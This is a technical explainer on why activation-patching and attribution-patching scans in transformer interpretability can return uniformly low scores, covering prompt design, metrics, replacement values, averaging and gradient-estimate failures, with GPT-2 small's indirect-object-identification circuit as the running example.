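# Interpreting low attribution scores in activation patching and circuit discovery

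## What attribution scores measure and when a score is low

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies the internal state of one part from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for every part gives each one a score. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what trained networks compute in terms of their internal parts. Attribution patching is a faster variant that estimates the same scores from gradients.

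Usually a few parts of the network have attribution scores that stand out. Sometimes, though, every score is close to zero even though the model answers correctly. The cause can lie in the experiment or in the network, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

### The transformer and the running example

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer adds its output to the stream. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several parallel attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and moves information from the highly weighted positions to the current one. An MLP layer transforms the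 vector at each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns it as the next token.

In this report, a component is any part of the model that the researcher scores as a unit, whether a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model). GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still the standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so scoring every head gives 144 scores. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

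*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the source of the running example, studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

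Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a set of components and connections that they proposed as its mechanism. At the end of the sentence, three of the circuit's 26 attention heads, which they called name mover heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Many later studies have examined this circuit, so it also serves as a reference for what scores look like when there is a mechanism to find.

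### One noising run and one denoising run

Patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a matched version in which the answer should differ. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt, with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the answer. The metric, Y, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on both prompts. Suppose Y is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. These figures, and those in the two runs that follow, are invented for illustration.

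Noising tests whether a component is needed. The researcher

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the output of one head;
2. runs the model on the clean prompt, but overwrites that head's output with the saved one when the computation reaches it;
3. lets all later layers recompute from the altered residual stream, and reads off the metric.

If the metric falls from +3 to +2.4, the head has a noising effect of 0.6. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. The researcher saves the head's output on the clean prompt, inserts it into the run on the corrupted prompt, and measures how much the metric rises. A rise from −3 to −2.1 is a denoising effect of 0.9.

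In symbols, let Y(clean; h ← corrupted) stand for the metric on the clean prompt when component h has its activation from the corrupted run. Then:

- total effect = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)
- single effect of h under noising = Y(clean) − Y(clean; h ← corrupted)
- single effect of h under denoising = Y(corrupted; h ← clean) − Y(corrupted)

The joint effect of a group G has the same form as the single effect, but with every member of G patched in the same run. Sign conventions differ between papers, so readers should check them before comparing scores. For instance, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order and then takes absolute values.

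A component that behaves identically on both prompts scores exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. In Nanda's example, every token before the second name is the same in both prompts. Since a transformer of this kind only passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, every component scores zero at those positions. Processing that recognises the text as English, or predicts a name at the end, also goes unscored to the extent that it runs the same way on both prompts. A score therefore measures how much of the difference between the two prompts passes through a component, which is narrower than the component's importance to the task.

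Noising and denoising can give the same component different scores. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring a late component to its clean state also brings in the results of all the clean computation before it. Denoising that component can therefore repair the answer even when earlier components, each of them necessary, would restore nothing alone. They describe noising as typically more sensitive, but this does not hold for every head. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The name mover L9H9 had an effect of 0.294 logits under noising and 2.575 under denoising. The gap of −2.281 is an interaction, the part of an effect that depends on the state of other components. In this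 case, it depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt.

Interactions can also make a joint effect differ from the sum of the separate effects. In the same experiment, noising the 26 circuit heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the two effects added up, noising all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19. It fell by 3.68, less than from noising the circuit alone. A joint effect can also be larger than the sum. For example, if either of two heads can perform a function without the other, noising each one alone has almost no effect, but noising both has a large one. This second case is the main concern when every score in a scan is low, because single effects don't reveal it.

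Faithfulness, the usual measure of a proposed circuit, is a joint effect. It measures how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced the outside heads' activations with their averages on sentences with three unrelated names, and the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56 logits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' figure of 1.44 logits for the heads outside the circuit is also a joint effect, but they used activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages. When a researcher builds a circuit from the top-ranked components, faithfulness is also a check on the low scores, because it measures the joint effect of all the components whose scores looked too low to include.

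### The gradient estimate and its cost

Exact patching takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) per component and prompt pair. This is practical for 144 heads, and *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, still patches all 1,152 heads one at a time before it patches the top-ranked ones together. Patching every neuron this way is much less practical. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model.

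Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate:

score of h = (h(clean) − h(corrupted)) · ∂Y/∂h

The first factor is the change in the component's activation between the two prompts. The second is the gradient of the metric Y, which is the rate at which Y changes with each number in that activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If a head's output changes by (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1, 0), the score is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. The score estimates the denoising effect if the gradient is taken on the corrupted run, and the noising effect if it is taken on the clean run.

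Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients, which is enough to score all components at once. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each head at each position would take 120,000 forward passes, while the estimate takes about as much compute as four, or roughly 30,000 times less. Refinements keep the basic product but change the gradient term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) summarises a common variant that averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input, and another that replaces the gradient with a relevance signal that conserves attribution from layer to layer.

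Under the formula, a score can be near zero because the activation hardly differs between the prompts, because the metric hardly responds to the activation, or because positive and negative products cancel. Saving the two factors along with their product is easy and shows which of these happened. In any of these cases, the exact effect may still be large, because the network between the component and the output is nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore treats exact patching as the reference for judging the estimate.

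### Low compared with what

A score of 0.05 logits can only be interpreted relative to the total effect. It is half of a total effect of 0.1 logits, but only 1.25% of a total effect of 4. For this reason, many researchers report the single effect divided by the total effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means fully restored performance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses the same scale so that scores from differently worded problems can be averaged. When the total effect is close to zero, however, the denominator is mostly noise, and the resulting shares can be enormous or have the wrong sign. It is better to look at both effects in logits before looking at their ratio.

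A second standard for judging whether a score is low is how much the effect varies between prompts. Suppose a head's effect averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompt pairs. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the mean is 0.1, so the score is indistinguishable from zero. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error is 0.01, so the same score is small but clearly nonzero. The spread can be wide even for large effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the joint effect of all heads as 3.68 ± 0.15, a 95% interval over 1,000 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 logits between individual pairs. A scan on a handful of prompts therefore can't show whether a component matters when the scores are a few hundredths of a logit.

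Some studies compare components with each other instead. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. This rule finds only heads whose effects stand out from the rest. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far from their mean, implies that at most a quarter of the heads can pass, and if all heads contributed equally, none would. On the IOI task, with swapped names for patching and logit difference as the metric, the rule detected only one of the three name mover heads, though every head it detected belonged to the published circuit.

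The third standard is the scores of a task whose circuit researchers already know. Most scores are near zero there too. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' data, L9H9 ranks first among the 144 heads under denoising but only twelfth under noising, where its 0.294 logits amount to 8% of the drop caused by noising all heads together. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the middle half of all gradient-based scores lies within ±0.0003 under denoising, while the highest reach about 1.2. Under noising, on the same prompts, the scores concentrate within about ±0.04. A median near zero is therefore normal. A scan is uniformly low when it lacks the upper tail, and someone who had run only that study's noising scan might have reported uniformly low scores. The comparison is fair only if both tasks use the same metric, patching direction and type of component,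 since a single neuron will usually score far below a whole layer.

### Possible explanations and the order of testing

A scan that is low by these standards has seven possible explanations. The table lists them in testing order, with the compute each test takes for the heads of GPT-2 small.

| Explanation | What is going on | First test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast between the prompts | The metric is nearly the same on both prompts, so a patch has no difference to carry over. | Compute the total effect and its standard error. | None beyond the runs already made |
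| Trivially solved task | A surface cue, such as one name being more common, settles the answer without the computation under study. | Run control prompts that lack the cue. | One forward pass per prompt |
| Failed estimate | The gradient formula gives a near-zero score to a component whose exact effect is large. | Patch a sample of components exactly. | About 20 passes per prompt pair for 20 components |
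| Work done in unscanned parts | The difference travels through components outside the scan, such as MLP layers in a scan of heads. | Patch the full output of every attention and MLP layer. | 24 passes per pair |
| Many small contributions | A large number of components each add a little, and only their joint effect is large. | Patch groups of increasing size. | A few dozen passes per pair |
| Redundancy | Two or more components can each support the answer, so changing one leaves the output nearly intact. | Remove suspected duplicates together and score the rest again. | A new scan for each group removed |
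| Unsuitable unit | The computation runs along a direction that cuts across the scored components, so none of them corresponds to it. | Score learned features or other directions. | Often the training of a second network |

Saving effort is only one reason for this order. If there is no total effect, or if a surface cue supplies the answer, the later tests have nothing to detect. A group patch that changes nothing would then look like evidence against a distributed mechanism, when in fact the prompts gave it nothing to transfer. Checking the estimate comes next because exact patching of a few components can be enough to show that the low scores are wrong. Coverage comes before grouping because grouping can't add components that the scan left out. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, and in such a scan, grouping heads would not capture a contribution from the MLP layers.

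Redundancy is tested late because the search for it grows so quickly, not because it is unlikely. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, each pair needs its own forward pass on every prompt pair, and there are far more of the larger groups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. More than one of the seven explanations can also hold at once. For example, a scan may miss the MLP layers and also contain heads that stand in for one another. A positive result on one test therefore justifies stopping only if the effect it uncovers is large enough to account for the total.

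## Checking that there is an effect to find: prompts, metric and averaging

The quickest way to check low scores from a scan is to run the model on both prompts of every pair and compute the total effect, which requires no patching. If the model still gives the original answer on the corrupted prompt by about the same margin, there is no effect to attribute and the low scores are correct.

A high success rate on the clean prompts doesn't rule this out. Suppose a model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.0 logits on the clean prompt, where "Mary" is correct, and by 2.8 on the corrupted prompt, where "John" is correct. The model gets the clean prompt right, but changing the words shifts its preference by only 0.2 logits. When the correct answers are swapped between the two prompts like this, half the sum of the two logit differences is the model's fixed preference for one name (here 2.9), and half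 the gap between them is its response to the changed words (here 0.1).

Many researchers filter their prompts beforehand. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) built their IOI dataset only from clean prompts that the model answers correctly. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in closing parentheses, also filtered the corrupted prompts. It kept a corrupted prompt only if the model gave that prompt's own answer a higher logit than the clean prompt's answer. With both filters, every pair has a positive total effect. The results then hold only for the pairs that passed, so the share of discarded pairs should be reported with the scores. If most pairs fail, that may already explain the low attribution scores.

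The mean total effect also needs a standard error. With the spread of about 2.4 logits between IOI pairs in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' data, 50 pairs give a standard error of 0.34, so a mean of 0.5 would be indistinguishable from zero. Checking the individual values can also reveal strong effects that cancel in the mean. If half the pairs have a total effect of +2 and the other half −2, perhaps because someone mislabelled the answers for one template, the mean is zero.

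Dividing by a total effect near zero is also a problem for single pairs, even when the mean total effect is large. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define faithfulness for one pair as the circuit's change in the metric divided by the full model's change. They find the worst values where the full model's change is small, and they attribute many of these values to the definition rather than to defects in the circuit. The same arithmetic applies to single effects. If a head has effects of 0.4 and 0.1 logits on two pairs with total effects of 4 and 0.02, the average of the two ratios is 2.55, which is unusable, but the ratio of the summed effects is 0.12, which is usable.

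### What a corrupted prompt can trace

A large total effect shows that something differs between the runs, but it may not be what the researcher wants to study. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which continues with "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which continues with "America". This finds components that handle Merkel differently from Biden. But both people are political leaders and both answers are countries, so the components that recognise a political leader or make the model output a country behave the same way in both runs and score zero.

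To find such components, the researcher needs a pair of prompts on which they behave differently. For example, pairing a prompt about the Colosseum's city with one about its country locates the components that determine which fact the model recalls. Changing the landmark instead, from the Colosseum to the Louvre, locates the components that process the landmark.

The same problem arises in multiple-choice tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* corrupts science exam questions by reordering the answer choices, which changes the correct label but not the question. Any processing that identifies the correct answer in the same way for both orders gets no score, so the scores mostly reflect how the model links that answer to its label. Someone looking for scientific knowledge could get low scores in the relevant layers and wrongly conclude that those layers do nothing. *When Models Decide and When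 They Bind* (2026) notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task" and uses two kinds, one that swaps the correct answer's symbol and one that swaps its content.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the prompt in the IOI task. The table uses "John and Mary … John" as the clean prompt, with "Mary" as the answer, and adds what goes unscored under each corruption.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs | What stays the same and goes unscored |
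|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is repeated, and so the identity and position of the answer | The two candidate names and their positions |
| Mary and John … Mary | The identity of the answer | The position of the answer, which is still the second name |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated | The two candidate names |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether one is repeated | The sentence structure and the expectation of a name |

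Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that this choice affects which heads a scan detects. In the scan that detected only one of the three name mover heads, they had changed just the second occurrence of the repeated name, so that the other name became the repeated one. When they instead replaced both names in the first clause with random ones, the same detection rule found all three, along with the two negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. This time it found no other heads, not even the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

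The results differ because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt in the second experiment. Restoring the S-inhibition heads can at best steer the name movers to the right position, where they copy a random name. Only restoring a head that carries "Mary" itself brings the answer back. Neither scan alone would have shown that the task depends on both groups of heads, and the S-inhibition heads' low scores in the second scan don't measure their importance.

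Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow corruptions, which change few properties, for exploring a model, and wide ones for confirming a proposed circuit. If all the scores in a scan are low, a wider corruption is worth trying, because the narrow one may have left the relevant computation unchanged. Noising is best for this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompts partly to make denoising more sensitive, so a wide corruption could lower denoising scores further.

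### The replacement value

Instead of taking activations from a matched prompt, researchers can insert a value that requires no prompt design. The usual choices are

- zero;
- the component's mean activation over the task's prompts;
- its activation on another randomly chosen prompt from the task (resampling).

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson add a fourth, the constant that minimises the average loss between the altered model's predictions and the original model's. They find it by gradient descent.

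Their argument for this constant starts from two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or enter a state that never occurred in training. All four replacements delete all the information the component carried about the prompt, because the inserted value doesn't depend on the prompt. If one of them raises the loss more than another, the excess must come from spoofing. The optimal constant has the smallest loss by definition, so it comes closest to measuring deletion alone.

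Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The third column of the table shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows the loss from the optimal constant divided by the loss from that row's method, for the median component.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Optimal loss as a share of this loss |
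|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over task prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | Activation from another task prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | Activation from the same sentence with other names | 1 | 88.9% |

By these ratios, a component with a loss of 0.03 under the optimal constant would have a loss of about 0.09 under mean replacement and 0.27 under zero, so a threshold for "low" can't carry over between methods. If zeroing a component barely changes the loss, the optimal constant would change it even less, so the model needs little of what that component carries, at least while the others are intact. A low score under the optimal constant doesn't imply a low score under zero. The ordering of the methods is guaranteed for Li and Janson's loss but not for the logit difference, which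 can move in either direction.

These methods can reveal only some of the components that matched prompts hide. The mean over IOI prompts and a resampled activation both still contain whatever all IOI prompts have in common, such as the expectation that a name comes next. Replacing an activation with zero removes this shared part but causes the most spoofing. Another option is to use the mean over unrelated text. Haklay and colleagues used a mean for a different reason. Their gender bias task allowed several designs of corrupted prompt, and each would have recovered different components, so they averaged over all four prompt types in the dataset.

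A circuit that works under one method of replacing activations may fail under another. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the model's total, with a faithfulness of 0.95 on its matched prompts. The circuit's faithfulness was poor under zero and mean replacement. The paper describes this as partly expected, since such replacements can produce activations unlike any the model normally processes.

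Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of its key words. They then run the model on the result and restore clean activations one component at a time. If the noise is too weak, the model can still recover the right answer, and the total effect disappears. Even at the usual strength, three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, the noise can disrupt more than the information it targets. Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers in GPT-2 small put 58% of their attention on the right name on clean prompts. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only 49% of it after noise.

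Noise can therefore lower scores, but it doesn't always. When five adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL were restored together on factual questions, the highest scores were two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), scores were up to four times more concentrated with swapped numbers than with noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, because the resulting prompts resemble normal text.

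Their experiments used only denoising and models of up to 6 billion parameters, but later work also found that the details of the intervention matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found that the discovered circuit changed with it. In another of its comparisons, switching from matched activations to means increased the circuit's size from 16 to 28, while its error changed only from 0.20 to 0.19. A researcher who gets low scores with one replacement should try at least one other before attributing them to the model.

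### Three meanings of "trivially solved"

Low scores throughout a scan don't by themselves show that the task is trivial for the model, though researchers sometimes explain them that way. A demanding computation with duplicated components can produce the same scores, as can a failed gradient estimate. "Trivial" can mean that the answer doesn't depend on the changed words, that it follows from a very shallow computation, or that the model's margin is too large for the metric to register a change, and each of these has its own test.

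**The answer does not depend on the changed words.** The total effect tests this directly. If it is near zero, the next step is to change other parts of the prompt, one at a time, until the answer changes. A new scan can then trace the effect of the change that worked. If no change to the prompt affects the answer, the model is giving a default response, such as the more common of two names, and the prompts don't test the intended ability.

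**The answer comes from the embeddings or a word-pair statistic.** After "Barack", a model can predict "Obama" from the last word alone. A scan of attention heads would be low on such a task, and rightly so. Four checks can detect this case:

1. *Compare with a bigram baseline.* A bigram baseline predicts the next token from the last one only, using counts from a large body of text. Running the model on the last token alone is a quick substitute. On IOI prompts that assign names to roles at random, any such rule is right only half of the time, so it can't explain GPT-2 small's 99.3%.
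2. *Remove all heads together.* Only attention moves information between positions, so without it the prediction depends on the last token alone. The researcher replaces every head's output with its mean over unrelated text and checks whether the model still favours the right answer.
3. *Read out predictions at early layers.* Applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after the first or second layer gives a provisional set of logits. If the logit difference has already reached its final size, the later layers contribute little to it.
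4. *Patch the last token's embedding.* If the prompts differ in their last token, patching its embedding alone shows how much of the total effect starts there. Patching the embeddings of all changed words would be uninformative, because it reproduces the other prompt and therefore the whole total effect.

If the two prompts have the same last token, removing all the heads by replacing their outputs with corrupted activations gives exactly the corrupted output, whatever the task. The 3.68 logits that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured for all 144 heads should therefore equal the total effect of their prompts, which doesn't show how shallow the task is. Finding the answer with an early readout is good evidence of a shallow computation, but failing to find it is only weak evidence against one, since early layers may store the answer in a form that the output matrix doesn't read.

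A large effect in the first layers is not a sign that the task is trivial either, because Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output on every task. Clear scores can also come from a shallow task, one that needs little more than a word-pair statistic. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron produces "Prize" from the combination. Noising would reveal both the head and the neuron.

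**The margin is too large for the metric.** If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference. Suppose noising a head lowers d from 10 to 7. The head supplies 30% of the margin, but the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.99909, and accuracy doesn't change. The same 3-logit drop from a margin of 1.5 would lower the probability from 0.82 to 0.18 and reverse the answer. Recomputing the scores as logit differences tests for this problem, and it takes no new runs if the researcher saved the logits.

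This saturation affects gradient estimates even more. The slope of the probability with respect to d is p(1 − p), which is about 0.000045 at a margin of 10. If the metric is the probability, attribution patching on the clean run multiplies every score by this slope, so the ranking within one prompt stays the same but all the scores look like zero. Prompts with small margins dominate an average over prompts, because the slope at a margin of 1 is more than 4,000 times as steep as at a margin of 10. The log-probability of the right answer also saturates at large margins, though not on a corrupted run where the right answer is unlikely.

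### Choosing the metric

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda restored each head's clean activation on IOI prompts with a swapped name. The right answer's average probability in the corrupted run was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Their rule counted a negative effect only below −0.027. The negative name mover L11H10 scored −0.022 and went undetected, although the logit difference detected it from the same runs. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both negative name movers.

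The metric can also change where an effect seems to occur. In the experiments on factual questions, Zhang and Nanda compared the summed MLP effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With swapped subjects, the last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large by logit difference. Someone using probability might therefore dismiss the middle tokens.

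Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference for exploration, as do Heimersheim and Nanda in their guide. One reason is that every component adds its output to the residual stream, so its contribution to the logits is roughly additive. Probability is less suitable because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value. Accuracy is worse still because it changes only when a component pushes the answer over a threshold.

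The logit difference can itself cause low scores. A component that raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally scores zero, which is appropriate when studying how the model chooses between the two names, but not when studying why it outputs a name at all. The metric can also give false positives. On the corrupted prompt, the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Recording the two logits separately reveals both cases.

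### Averages that cancel

Even with suitable prompts and a suitable metric, averaging can hide an effect. Suppose noising a head lowers the logit difference by 0.9 and 0.7 on two prompts and raises it by 0.4 on two others. The average of the signed effects is 0.2, while the average size is 0.6. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the |effects|

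It is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In the example, it is 1 − 0.8/2.4, or about 0.67. Kramár and colleagues report that effects often cancel across IOI prompts in models of several sizes. They therefore take the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging, but they did not measure how many false negatives this prevents.

Averaging absolute values prevents effects from cancelling even when they should. If a patch disturbs the output in an arbitrary direction on each prompt, and the effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the average absolute effect is still about 0.4 logits. It is best to report both the signed and the absolute average. When a component has a large absolute average but a signed average near zero, individual prompts should be checked to see whether the sign depends on some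 property, such as the order of the names.

Taking absolute values also doesn't help when a component matters only for some prompts. If a head has an effect of 1 logit on one template in ten and none on the others, the average effect and the average absolute effect are both 0.1. Averaging each template separately would reveal the effect. This is a realistic concern, since Wu and colleagues found that differently worded templates activate different circuits. Splitting by word frequency seems less useful, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits for common and rare words looked different on a copying task but found no reliable evidence that they performed different computations.

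Cancellation can also occur within a single prompt, when a component's scores at different token positions have opposite signs. Haklay and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by ranking the connections between components in two ways. One ranking summed absolute scores over positions and prompts, so nothing could cancel. The other summed signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between subsets of the data ranked by the same method. Among the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

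So cancellation across positions can remove an important connection from the top of a ranking. But about five sixths of the top connections stayed there, which suggests that cancellation would rarely make scores low across a whole scan. Summing over positions can also move a connection up the ranking, because small scores at many positions may add up to more than another connection's large score at a single position. Haklay and colleagues found differences of a similar size when they compared the sum over positions with the maximum.

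Their remedy is to score each position separately, including connections that run between positions. For those connections, they recompute a head's output with one of its inputs replaced before applying the gradient. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, the resulting circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Exact patching can also be done one position at a time. This keeps opposing effects from offsetting each other inside the network, as they can when a head is patched at all positions at once, but it requires one run per position.

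Prompts of different lengths make this harder, since the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject, then add the signed scores within each span and average them over prompts. This requires every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order, and some positive and negative scores can still cancel. When a scan gives low scores, it is safest to save the score for every prompt and position and check the signs before combining them.

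## Checking the gradient approximation

If the total effect is clearly above zero and the metric responds to it, the gradient estimate is the next thing to check. A real patch can move an activation far enough that the gradient changes along the way, so the exact effect can be large even when the score is near zero.

Kramár and colleagues traced many false negatives (components that matter but receive a low score) to saturated attention and cancellation between paths. AtP*, their modified version of attribution patching, has a correction for each. The choice of metric can also cause false negatives, and when it does, it affects every score in the scan.

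### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the two gives that position a raw score, and the softmax function converts the raw scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position follows a sigmoid curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here x is the raw score of that position minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others.

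Suppose x is 8 on the clean prompt and −8 once the corrupted key is patched in. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, a change of −0.9993. The slope of the curve at 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient estimate is −16 × 0.000335 = −0.0054. If moving all of the head's attention away from this position lowers the output metric by 3 logits, the exact effect is about 3 logits and the attribution score is 0.016.

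Taking the gradient on the corrupted run doesn't help in this case, because the slope at −8 is just as small. If only one end of the curve is saturated, the two estimates disagree. Between x = 8 and x = 0, the weight changes by 0.4997. The gradient at 8 gives an estimate of 0.0027, while the gradient at 0 gives 2.0, about four times the actual change. Computing both estimates takes one extra backward pass, and any component that scores low on one and high on the other should be patched exactly.

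Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a corrupted prompt about Beijing. They ranked the attention heads' queries, keys, values and outputs at every position, first by exact effect and then by attribution score. Many queries and keys ranked high by exact effect but low by attribution score. Patching them often changed an attention weight considerably, as expected if saturation was the cause.

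Their correction recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it. For a query, the researcher

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the query;
2. runs it on the clean prompt and saves the keys and attention weights;
3. computes the weights that the corrupted query would produce with the clean keys;
4. multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights.

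For a key, the calculation swaps one key at a time and adds up the changes over all queries that attend to it. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In the example above, the correction gives the exact change in the attention weight, −0.9993, and the gradient approximates only the network after the softmax. On the Barcelona prompt, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

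However, it only covers a head's own queries and keys. If an early head matters because its output changes a later head's query, the early head's score still depends on the gradient through the later head's softmax. Saturation can therefore still affect a scan of whole-head outputs, such as the 144 scores for GPT-2 small.

### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. The two effects can have opposite signs, for instance when later layers offset part of the component's contribution (self-repair). Suppose noising a component changes the metric by −2.0 directly and by +1.8 indirectly, so the exact effect is −0.2. If the gradient approximation is correct for the direct effect but 11% too large for the indirect effect (+1.998), the attribution score is −0.002, which is 100 times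 too small.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with GradDrop, which computes the scores once for each layer with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single layer, zeroing that layer's gradient leaves only the direct effect of −2.0. GradDrop then sums the absolute scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, the component would get (2.0 + 10 × 0.002)/11, or about 0.18, since zeroing the gradient at its own layer gives a score of zero and zeroing it at any of the other ten leaves the score at 0.002. The result is close to the true value of 0.2 only by coincidence, but it is high enough for the component to be selected for exact patching.

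In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. For two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the exact total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused. It is less useful for averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair.

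Cancellation usually hides modest effects, because it leaves only the small difference between two larger ones. Saturation is therefore a more likely explanation for a missing effect of several logits.

### Metrics with no gradient at the starting point

Some researchers measure the effect of a patch by how far the whole next-token distribution moves, which is convenient when there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

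KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

The KL divergence compares each token's probability in the clean run, p, with its probability in the patched run, q. Its derivative with respect to a token's logit in the patched run is q − p. Before any patch, q equals p for every token, so these derivatives are all zero. By the chain rule, every component's gradient is then zero too, so every first-order noising score is exactly zero, whatever the model and the task.

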